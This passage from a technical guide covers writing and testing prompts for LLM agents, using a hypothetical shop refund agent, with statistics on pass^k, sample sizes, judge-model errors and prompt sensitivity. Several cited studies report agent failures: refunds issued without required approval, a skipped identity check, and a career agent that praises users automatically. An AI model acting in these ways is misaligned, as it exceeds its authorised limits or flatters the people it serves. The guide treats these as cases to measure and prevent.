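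This reduces the number of rules in the context for a typical request, but the model may not open the file it needs, so the short description has to mention when the file matters. The refund agent is more likely to open a file described as "Read before refunding software, food or gift cards" than one described as "Further information about returns". The harness may have to load the file again after a compaction.

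*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared this approach with an instruction file that was always in the context, and with no file. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 real tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each condition.

| Instructions | Claude Code: tasks solved | Codex: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
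| None | 53% | 59% |
| Full file always in the context | 56% | 57% |
| Files opened when needed | 56% | 53% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. For two of the three projects, the files opened on demand also contained roughly 10 and 18 times as many words as the original, so the conditions differed in the amount of text as well as in how it reached the agent. In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents generally had the information they needed but made mistakes in using it.

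One piece of added text did seem to help. The instruction file for opshin, one of the three projects, warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the file always present, and 1.7 times when it could open the file itself. It finished about 24% sooner in both conditions with the file. The result comes from only a handful of tasks, Khatri noticed it after the fact, and Codex did not finish any sooner with the file. But it makes sense, because the agent would otherwise have learned how long the tests take only by waiting for them.

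For the refund agent, ordinary code could often choose the instructions. The order database already records that a customer bought software, so the harness can add the software policy before the model decides. The model then doesn't have to identify which policy it needs. On-demand files are more useful when the need for a policy becomes clear only during the conversation, for example when a customer mentions that the buyer has died.

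### Splitting the work among model calls

Another option is to divide the rules among several calls to the model. For instance, one call could decide on the refund using only the refund rules, and another could write the message using the rules about tone.

Under the basic formula, this gains nothing. If one call has $N_1$ rules and the other has $N_2$, the chance that both follow all their rules is

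$$p^{N_1} \times p^{N_2} = p^{N_1 + N_2}$$

which is the same as for a single call with all the rules. Splitting helps only if $p$ rises when each call has fewer rules. The measurements suggest that it does, and the gain could be large. If Claude Sonnet 5 satisfied ten rules 94% of the time in each of four separate calls, it would satisfy all 40 in 77% of cases instead of 24%.

That is an optimistic estimate. In an essay, all the rules govern the same text, so four calls that each handled ten rules would undo one another's work. Refunds are easier to split, but the second call depends on what the first one passes to it. If the first call approves $60 but leaves the amount out of its note, the message to the customer may state the wrong amount.

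There is little direct evidence that splitting a prompt helps. Eliav recommends dividing a prompt once it has about 40 simultaneous rules, but lists testing this as future work. In the customer-service experiment by Dennis and colleagues, an agent with the whole procedure in its prompt did better than one that received each step separately.

Elder and colleagues tested whether extra model calls could repair an answer. The model wrote a first answer and then five rewrites, and a judge model picked the best one. With ten rules, this raised the share of rules that Llama-3.3-70B followed from 66% to 70%. The share reached 75% when code that checked the rules exactly replaced the judge, which was right only 73% of the time. They also tried a separate rewrite for each broken rule and another call to merge the results, but this used far more computation for a small improvement. These are older models,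 but the result suggests that a repair step is limited by how well it detects mistakes.

Splitting can also repeat work. Upsun's four reviewers all read the same changes and surrounding files, and often reported the same faults. Upsun concludes that separate agents are worthwhile when they read different material, such as independent parts of a large program, but acknowledges that a dedicated security reviewer might still be better where security is the main concern.

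### Shortening the refund agent's prompt

Coding agents provide most of the evidence for cutting, and they differ from the refund agent in an important way. Models learn a lot about good code in training, so a rule on that subject may be unnecessary, unlike a rule that sets the shop's own refund policy. The shop might sort its 40 rules like this:

| Kind of rule | Number | What to do |
|---|---|---|
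| Who gets a refund, and when approval is needed | 9 | Keep in the system prompt |
| Special rules for software, food and gift cards | 12 | Have the harness add them for orders that contain these products |
| Politeness and clear writing | 10 | Delete in small groups and test again |
| Repeats of what a tool description already contains | 5 | Delete from the system prompt |
| Facts about the shop, such as opening hours | 4 | Move to a file that the agent can open |

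If every deletion holds up, nine rules remain in the system prompt, and a few more join them when the order requires it. The procedure for deleting a group would be:

1. Write at least one test case for every rule in the group, including rules for rare situations.
2. Run the cases with the current prompt, often enough to tell a real change from chance.
3. Delete the group and run the same cases again, along with the cases for the rest of the prompt.
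4. Restore any rule whose absence makes the agent behave worse.

People are most likely to skip the first step. Suppose one of the rules about writing forbids the agent from promising a delivery date, and none of the shop's tests involves a late parcel. Deleting the rule won't change the test results, however much it matters to customers. If the tests contain only ordinary requests, every rarely used rule will look unnecessary.

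The shop should add the deleted rules, with their test cases, to its list of requirements left out of the prompt.

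## Testing an agent that behaves differently from run to run

The refund agent may handle a request correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so the shop has to estimate how often the agent succeeds. To do that, the shop needs a precise definition of success and enough runs to rule out luck.

### Turning a rule into a test

The rewritten approval rule forbids the agent to issue a refund above $200 until a manager has approved it for that order. To test it, the shop chooses a situation where the rule matters, such as an entitled customer who asks for $260 back when no manager has approved anything. It defines a breach as any call to the refund tool for more than $200 on an order without approval. It then has to decide where to look:

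| Where to look | A breach this would reveal | A problem this would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The database after the run | A $260 refund with no approval | A forbidden refund call that failed because the payment service was down |
| The tool calls in the trace | Any refund call that came before the approval | A false promise to the customer |
| The wording of the messages | "Your $260 is on its way" when it isn't | A payment that the agent never mentions |

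Checking only the end state can miss a broken rule that happened to do no harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller was the account holder, so the final database is correct, but a stranger who guessed a booking reference could have changed the booking the same way.

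Each prohibition also needs a test in which the agent should act. An agent that transferred every customer to a person would never breach the approval rule, and only a test with an ordinary $60 refund would expose the problem.

Kohl and colleagues write checks on traces as assertions, which are lines of code that stop with an error if what happened differs from what should have happened. They arrange the tests in a pyramid. The bottom level has many cheap tests of single parts, such as whether a tool returns the right order. The middle level tests parts working together, and the top level has a few tests of the whole agent. Each level runs only if the one below passes, so the shop doesn't run 300 conversations with a model when a tool is broken.

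*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the same checks can run on traces the shop has already stored, without any model fees. A breach in a stored trace really happened, so these checks can find problems in the current agent, but they can't show how a new prompt will behave.

Tests can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues report that other researchers found errors, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Before blaming the agent for a failure, somebody should read the trace and check that the expected result was correct.

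### Rules too vague to test

Nobody can write an assertion for "be friendly but don't flatter", because the rule doesn't define what counts as breaking it. Nepal, Soh and colleagues examined how rules like this work in practice in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026). They analysed all 17,930 turns of conversation between 185 young adults and a GPT-4o-based agent that helped them reflect on their careers. The trial ran twice, with different participants and a different system prompt each time.

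| Instruction | Prompt | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Second | Complied in 72% of replies |
| Don't "automatically validate everything the user says" | Second | Praised or reassured the user in 51.7% of its turns |
| Ask "gently challenging" questions | Second | Challenged the user in 1.2% of its turns |
| Ask one question at a time | First | Asked for two or more answers in 39% of its turns |
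| Get at least 15 responses per session | First | Did so in 7% of sessions |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that could be checked from its output. But it mostly ignored one rule that is easy to check, the minimum of 15 responses. Compliance with the length limit fell during a session, from 82% of early replies to 62% of those after the fifteenth turn, so a test of only the first reply would have overstated the agent's compliance.

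It is debatable whether praise in half the turns breaks the rule, because the rule doesn't state how much praise is too much, and about 40% of the praise consisted of brief openers such as "Great". Nepal and colleagues used a better test, based on the rule's word "automatically", which compared how often praise followed different kinds of message. The rate was between 48% and 57% whether the participant was exploring options, describing a bad day, revising a plan or typing fewer than ten words. It rose to 67% only after the participant committed to something. Because the praise depended so little on what the participant wrote, it was automatic in a fairly clear sense.

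The instruction to challenge users seems to have had no effect, because the agent challenged them in 1.1% of turns under the first prompt, which never asked for it. Praise fell from 84% of turns under a mild instruction to 52% under a firmer one, though the change of participants might explain some of the drop. These rates describe one model from 2024 and probably don't apply to current ones. The more lasting lesson is that nobody running the trial knew how often the agent praised or challenged users until someone counted.

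Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing the rule about validation with "at most one affirming clause per turn", and none in a turn that asks the user to decide something. They haven't tested whether agents follow the new version better, but testers could see when an agent broke it. The shop could similarly replace "don't be pushy" with "offer a replacement product at most once per conversation".

A test of compliance doesn't show whether the rule is good. The prompts told the agent to get participants to settle on goals and plans, and it did so persistently. Participants it pressed more often ended the trial with more doubts about their careers, while the amount of praise made no detectable difference. The agent may have pressed undecided people more, so this doesn't prove that the pressure caused the doubt. Still, the shop should track complaints and reversed refunds as well as compliance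 with its rules.

### When the judge model is wrong

Recognizing praise, unlike counting sentences, takes judgement, so Nepal and colleagues used judge models instead of code. They first tested the models against people. Two people independently labelled 200 turns, and the labels they agreed on became the answer key. A judge qualified for a category only if it agreed with the key nearly as well as the two people had agreed with each other. A mid-priced version of GPT-5.6 qualified for ten of the twelve categories. It failed on the two rarest, one of which was "challenge", so Claude Sonnet 5 judged those.

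Accuracy is a misleading measure of a judge when breaches are rare. If the refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs, a judge that always outputs "no breach" is right 98% of the time but detects none of the breaches. The shop therefore needs to use its hand-labelled runs to measure both the share of real breaches that the judge detects and the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags.

Suppose the judge catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of clean runs. In 1,000 runs with 20 breaches, it flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 clean runs. The shop would see a breach rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the flagged runs would be innocent. Adding runs doesn't reduce this error. If the shop knows both figures, it can correct for them:

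$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

When breaches are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate. If that rate were 6%, the same 67 flags would imply a true breach rate of 0.8%. For an important rule, a person should read all 67 flagged runs and a sample of the others. Where code can't check the runs, Bhardwaj recommends averaging several verdicts from the judge. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

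### How many runs a test needs

Let $p$ be the chance that an agent succeeds in one run of a task. Researchers report two measures for $k$ runs, and their names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success, and pass^k is the chance that every run succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@8 of 99.999999% and a pass^8 of $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works. The shop can't pay a customer eight times and keep the best attempt, so it needs pass^k.

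If the shop tests several tasks, it should calculate pass^k for each one and then average the results. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both have an average success rate of 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. With the second agent, the shop can also find the task that always fails and send those customers to a person.

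For the approval rule, the shop wants to know how rare a failure is, and its tests may not contain any. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. Failure rates for which this chance is below 5% are ruled out at 95% confidence, which leaves

$$f \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
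| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 300 runs all succeed, the shop can claim a failure rate below 1%, but nothing stronger. If one run fails, the shop can't dismiss it as a fluke and needs about 470 runs in total to make the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that the tested runs resemble those customers will produce. If all 300 runs use the same polite request for $260, the result applies only to that request. Testing a mix of amounts, products and wordings drawn from real conversations would support a much more useful claim.

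### Comparing two versions

After changing a prompt, the shop wants to know whether the agent has become worse. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. To distinguish success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with those error rates, each version needs about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

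runs. The 7.85 comes from the error rates: it is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where the two numbers are the matching points on the normal curve.

| Old version | New version | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 80 |
| 80% | 70% | 290 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% | 77% | 2,900 |
| 80% | 79% | 25,600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A team that tries 50 conversations before and after an edit will notice a very large drop in performance, but it has little chance of noticing a drop of three percentage points.

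Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the cost considerably. Tasks that both versions pass, or both fail, don't help to tell them apart, so the number of tasks depends on $d$, the share on which the results differ:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{d}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Suppose that on 6% of tasks only the old version succeeds, and on 3% only the new version does. Then $d$ is 9%, and the shop can detect the three-point drop with about 780 tasks, each run once with each version. If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would differ on about 34% of tasks, and the shop would need 2,900 again. Pairing helps most when the same tasks are easy or hard for both versions. An erratic agent gives different results even when nothing has changed, so finding its regressions takes more tasks.

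Running 50 tasks 20 times each measures the agent's performance on those 50 tasks very precisely, but it is not equivalent to running 1,000 different tasks. If none of the 50 involves a gift card, the shop still won't know how the agent handles gift cards.

Testing many rules separately also makes a false alarm more likely. With 40 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%$. Bhardwaj uses a standard correction that requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

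### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Most testing software reports only "pass" or "fail". AgentAssay, the open-source tool that Bhardwaj published in March 2026, adds "inconclusive" for tests with too few runs to decide. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate, a range built so that it contains the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. The verdict is a pass if the whole range is at or above the required rate, a fail if the whole range is below it, and inconclusive otherwise. Here is an agent that succeeds in 90% of its test runs when the shop requires 85%:

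| Runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

When comparing versions, AgentAssay returns a pass only if it finds no significant drop and the test had enough runs to detect one. This prevents the common mistake of running ten conversations, seeing no significant difference and concluding that nothing has changed.

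The tool returns a fail only if the observed drop in the success rate is both significant and at least a chosen size, such as ten points. The minimum size has a drawback that Bhardwaj doesn't discuss. If the true success rate fell by exactly ten points, the observed drop would be smaller than ten about half the time, and the tool wouldn't return a fail. A team that wants to catch drops of ten points should set the minimum lower.

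After an inconclusive result, it's tempting to keep adding runs and stop as soon as the verdict becomes a pass. Each extra look gives luck another chance, so the real error rate rises above 5%. Sequential testing allows for repeated looks. AgentAssay uses a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, which keeps a running score of the evidence for one success rate over another. To decide between 90% and 80%, with a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one, it works like this:

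1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each success, add $\ln(0.80/0.90) = -0.118$. After each failure, add $\ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693$.
3. Stop with a pass if the score reaches $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$.
4. Stop with a fail if it reaches $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$.

An agent passes if its first 20 runs all succeed and fails if its first five all fail. When results are mixed, each failure cancels out about six successes. The test takes about 54 runs on average if the true success rate is either 90% or 80%, and longer if the rate lies in between. A test of fixed size with the same error rates takes about 100 runs. Bhardwaj's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34, which don't match the formulas in the same paper.

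Bhardwaj reports a larger reduction in runs. In experiments with four models, sequential tests stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100. But the success rate was 100% throughout, which is the easiest case for stopping early. Since no version got worse, the experiments can't show whether the shorter tests would have caught a regression. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation.

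AgentAssay can also compare "fingerprints" of the traces, which summarize features such as length and tool use. This comparison detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, even though every run passed. It could be a useful early warning, but an agent that writes longer messages hasn't necessarily become worse.

### Choosing which cases to test

Repeated runs show how reliably the agent handles a case, but the shop also has to choose the cases. If 12 yes-or-no conditions could affect a refund, there are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations. Running each one 60 times would take almost 246,000 conversations.

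Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values. For any two conditions, the tests must then include yes with yes, yes with no, no with yes, and no with no. For 12 conditions, seven tests are enough:

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $200 | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer is entitled | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
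| Memory contains an old approval | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Customer paid by gift card | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Order includes software | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Parcel arrived damaged | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Earlier refund on this order | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Manager is available | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Customer asks for a person | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
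| Compaction has happened | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Order was a gift | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Customer is angry | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes |

In test 1, the answer to every condition is no, so every pair of conditions has a test where both answers are no. Each condition is "yes" in a different set of four of the other six tests. Any two sets of four out of six overlap, so every pair also has a test where both answers are yes. Because no two sets are the same, each condition in a pair is also "yes" without the other in at least one test. Running each of the seven tests 60 times takes 420 conversations.

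The seven tests in the table can miss faults that need three conditions at once. None of them combines an entitled customer, a refund above $200 and an old approval in memory. That combination made the agent pay a second customer without approval in the earlier example, so these tests would probably not have caught the fault. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, so no set of seven tests could cover them all. Covering every group of three would take roughly twice as many tests. The shop could instead start with the pairs, then add the combinations that worry it most and every case that has already gone wrong.

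Tests based only on yes-or-no conditions can also miss values near a limit. A rule that applies "above $200" should be tested at $200.00 and $200.01, where a misreading would show.

Bhardwaj proposes several measures of how much a set of tests has covered. One is the share of the agent's tools that the tests made it call. Another is the share of possible paths, meaning sequences of actions. Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj borrows an estimate that ecologists use to count unseen species:

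$$\text{estimated total} = d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of different paths seen so far, $f_1$ is the number seen exactly once, and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If the refund agent has taken 30 paths, with 10 seen once and 5 seen twice, the estimate is $30 + 100/10 = 40$, so the tests have covered about 75% of the paths. Many paths seen only once suggest that more remain to be found. The agent may not handle a covered path correctly every time, so the important ones still need repeated runs.

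### What projects test today

Few public projects test their agents this thoroughly. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub.

| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 60.5% |
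| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 49.7% |
| Tests of hostile instructions or other attacks on the model | 5.1% |

Conventional tests check that tools, settings and storage work. They are worth having because a misread argument can cause a wrong refund as easily as a misunderstood rule can. Tests of safety limits check whether an action crosses a boundary. Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to confirm that it can't open forbidden sites. Evaluations check the model's choices. For example, Gemini CLI's tests check whether the agent picks the expected sequence of tools.

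Dai and colleagues recorded whether each kind of test was present, but not how good it was or how often a project repeated it, so a project that has an evaluation may still test its agent poorly. A company may also keep its evaluations private even when its code is public. The figures therefore cover only what outsiders can inspect, and commercial agents could be tested better or worse than the figures suggest.

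### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

In the largest study of consistency so far, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton (ICML 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench with no known errors. Each model tried each task five times, at temperature zero where its settings allowed.

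To measure consistency, they took the share of successful runs for each task, $\hat{p}_t$, and averaged over all $T$ tasks:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. An agent that approves the same refund in three runs out of five scores only 0.04, and one that approves it in four scores 0.36. When $C$ is computed from true success rates, two runs of the same task disagree with probability $(1-C)/2$. With only five runs, the score tends to be somewhat too high. A task with an even chance of success should score 0, but its five-run score averages 0.2 because chance often produces lopsided results, such as four successes and one failure.

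Rabanser and colleagues also measured how well agents cope with faults and reworded requests, whether their stated confidence matches their results, and how much harm their errors could do. They combined most of these measures into one reliability score but reported harm separately, so that rare disasters wouldn't be lost in an average. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Consistency stayed low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

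*New Paper*, in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced an earlier version of their study, gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Those figures are out of date because the researchers have since corrected their consistency calculation. The study doesn't include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also covers 15 agents and reaches the same conclusion.

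The study has other limits. It used one harness per benchmark, and a better harness might make the same models more consistent. A judge model assessed the rule violations. With only 26 airline tasks, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of up to 8 points, so small differences between models on τ-bench mean little. The study also ran the models at temperature zero, which removes one source of variation and could make some agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

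The consistency score can also fall when an agent improves. An agent that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, even though most customers would prefer the second. Part of the gap between accuracy and consistency therefore comes from how the score is calculated. For a shop, pass^k is a better guide because it counts only success. This objection doesn't apply to the study's poor results on reworded requests and on recognizing likely failures, which come from other measures.

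Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, though they accept that it would not if an agent were capable enough to be right every time. At the same accuracy, an agent that always fails on the same few tasks is much easier to manage than one that fails at random. In *New Paper*, they estimate that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for this. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the last, so they reject a straight-line extension of the recent trend, which would bring reliability to 100% in about three years.

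Models have improved since the study, and these thresholds may be closer than the study suggested. The shop would still have to show that its own agent had reached them. If it handles 5,000 refunds above $200 a year, an agent that follows the approval rule 99% of the time makes 50 unapproved payments, and one that follows it 99.9% of the time makes five. Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, and supporting 99.999% takes 300,000. At ten cents a run, those 300,000 runs cost $30,000 for one version of the prompt.

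## Testing how small edits change behaviour

Those 300,000 runs would support a claim about only one version of the prompt, and correcting a typo creates a new version. The shop can't rerun all its tests after every small edit, so it's useful to measure how much the agent's behaviour changes after edits that shouldn't matter.

### The basic test

The developer makes a change that should not affect behaviour, runs the same tasks with both prompts, and compares the results task by task. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. It helps when the right output is hard to specify, because the tester only has to know how two outputs should relate. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review that collected 191 such relations from research on language processing. One of the simplest is that paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same.

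An agent's outputs don't need identical wording to count as the same, so *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares the final state of the system instead. If the agent refunds $60 under both versions, it passes, even if it words the message differently or looks up the order twice.

Lin and Liu measure the effect of an edit as the average difference between paired scores. For $n$ tasks, that is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left[s(x,\ \text{edited prompt}) - s(x,\ \text{original prompt})\right]$$

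where $s$ is the agent's score on task $x$. The developer should also run the original prompt twice, to see how much the results vary without any edit.

### Rewording

Wording can affect whether an agent uses a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models the same questions in five wordings. One question was how many heavy atoms a molecule has, and the models had a tool that counts them. Under four wordings, Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it tried to count the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

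An older and larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, used its tools in at most 3% of attempts under the one wording that asked for the answer alone, and in at least 61% under the others. A model could reasonably take that request as an instruction to do nothing else. Without that clause, the model called a tool under every wording. An edit that seems neutral to its author may therefore change the prompt's meaning.

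In most of these tests, the models called tools by writing a line of plain text. When three of them used their built-in tool-call format on the molecule questions instead, they called the tool every time with every wording. But on questions about financial tables, where the tools return only part of the answer, Mistral-Small-24B called a tool in 28% to 90% of attempts, depending on the wording, even with its built-in format.

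When the prompt already contained the tool's result, each model's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions varied only slightly across the five wordings, by at most 6 points. The refund agent's harness could similarly look up the order before the model's first step, so that the model always has the amount.

Wording may matter most when the instructions leave the agent many choices. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes an 80-run pilot with agents that could choose what to do. In an education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction. It did so in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and this was the most striking of several comparisons, but a change from none to all ten is unlikely to be chance. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues also found that rewording did little harm on τ-bench,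 where few sequences of tool calls make sense, but caused marked drops for several models on the open-ended GAIA tasks.

Gupta tested agents on shop and support tasks, among others. Agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original requests and 88.1% with altered ones. Rewording alone may account for only part of the drop, because the altered requests could also contain irrelevant details or customers correcting themselves. The test covered only 20 tasks and changed the user's request, not the system prompt.

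In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, using close variants of the same instruction. They took 541 prompts with requirements that code can check, such as a minimum number of words, and wrote nine variants of each. A model succeeded on a set only if it passed all ten versions. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the sets of ten, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest drop among 46 models was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

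These drops look worse than they are, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had passed each version 95.9% of the time, with independent failures, it would have passed all ten in only $0.959^{10} \approx 66\%$ of cases, which is lower than its actual 78.4%. Some of the variants also changed the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

The results for rewording alone are more relevant. GPT-5 followed the original instruction and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases. In another 5.5%, it followed the original but failed at least one rewording. Some of those failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

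### Layout

Older models could be extremely sensitive to prompt formatting. Eliav cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some models. The typical effect was smaller, and the figure is a poor guide to current models.

In Eliav's own tests, no layout was reliably best for rules, but layout mattered more when models had to find facts in very long texts. Eliav described invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, presented the same facts in four layouts, and asked models about them. Recall was nearly perfect until the texts reached somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst layouts, and the best layout for one model could be the worst for another.

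The refund agent's 40 rules are much shorter than that, so their layout probably matters less. A developer should focus more on the layout of any long policy documents the harness adds to the context.

### Order

The order of rules can affect behaviour even when the rules are compatible. Purpura and colleagues found that most models followed rules near the start of a list more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models did better with later ones. Moving the approval rule to the end could therefore improve compliance in one model and reduce it in another.

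Small models can be very sensitive to where an instruction is placed in the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the task was to name the topic of a news item or decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, moving the instruction away from the text lowered the five main models' accuracy by 6 to 47 points. The same change had little effect on two reasoning benchmarks. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may not recognize a short text as something to classify unless the instruction is next to it, but they didn't test this.

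McMillan (2026) tested a coding agent with a stronger model in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, running 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An instruction file told the agent to begin every function with the comment "@tracked". McMillan tried this rule at five positions in a 250-line file, varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, and spread other instructions over several files. None of these changes detectably affected how often the agent added the comment.

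The result for length is firmer than the result for position, where the analysis gave no positive evidence that the effect was zero. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference between positions, but it could have missed smaller ones. It also tested one trivial rule, which is easier to follow than a conditional rule about refunds. The coding task mattered much more than the file, with a 26-point gap between two of the tasks.

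Order seems to matter more when one instruction is meant to override another. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt told it to read a reference file, even when it had no tools for reading files. In four test cases it kept trying until it ran out of time. Adding an exception below the instruction fixed two of them. Moving the exception above the instruction and stating that the exception took precedence fixed all four.

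The paper attributes this to the agent beginning the tool call before it reached the exception. That can't be literally true, because a model receives the whole prompt before it produces any output. The second version also had different wording, so the wording rather than the position may have fixed the last two cases.

### Why an unrelated edit can have an effect

An unrelated edit can have an effect because attention works across the whole context. As the model processes a token, it compares that token with all the earlier ones and gives each comparison a score. For token $i$ and an earlier token $j$, it turns the score $s_{ij}$ into a weight:

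$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

This is the same calculation that turns scores into probabilities for the next token. The model combines information from these tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats the process in many layers. In this standard design, every earlier token gets some weight, because $e^{s}$ is never zero. A new paragraph adds terms to the sum in the denominator, so it slightly changes the weights of all the other tokens.

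A heading only adds tokens to the prompt. If a shop adds a paragraph about gift wrapping to its agent's prompt, even under its own heading, the model processes it along with the refund rules when it decides on a $260 refund.

But this only makes interference possible. The new paragraph's weights may be too small to change any decision, and models learn in training to ignore much irrelevant text. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that the mechanism doesn't prove interference in any particular agent, so the developer has to measure it.

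### The "Instruction Bleed" experiment

In *Instruction Bleed* (June 2026), Lin and Liu tested how small prompt edits changed the behaviour of their job-rating agent, the open-source program career-ops. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored how well a candidate's CV matched each job, from 1 to 5. They ran each combination of 12 job descriptions and four prompt versions three times, for a total of 144 runs. The average score with the original prompt was 2.72.

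| Edit | Change in average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated 200-line module for evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Add a "Professional Chef" category to the shared rules file | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Change headings, emoji and section order in other modules | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 12 jobs after the chef category was added to the file, although none of the 12 involved cooking. This was the only edit whose interval excluded zero, and no edit changed a recommendation.

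However, the chef category was in a table that the agent uses to sort jobs by type, and Lin and Liu chose the CV score as their main measure because it depends most directly on that table. The recipe module, which was wholly unrelated, had no detectable effect. The experiment is therefore evidence that an irrelevant entry can affect a task that uses the same file, but it is weaker evidence that an edit anywhere can affect any task.

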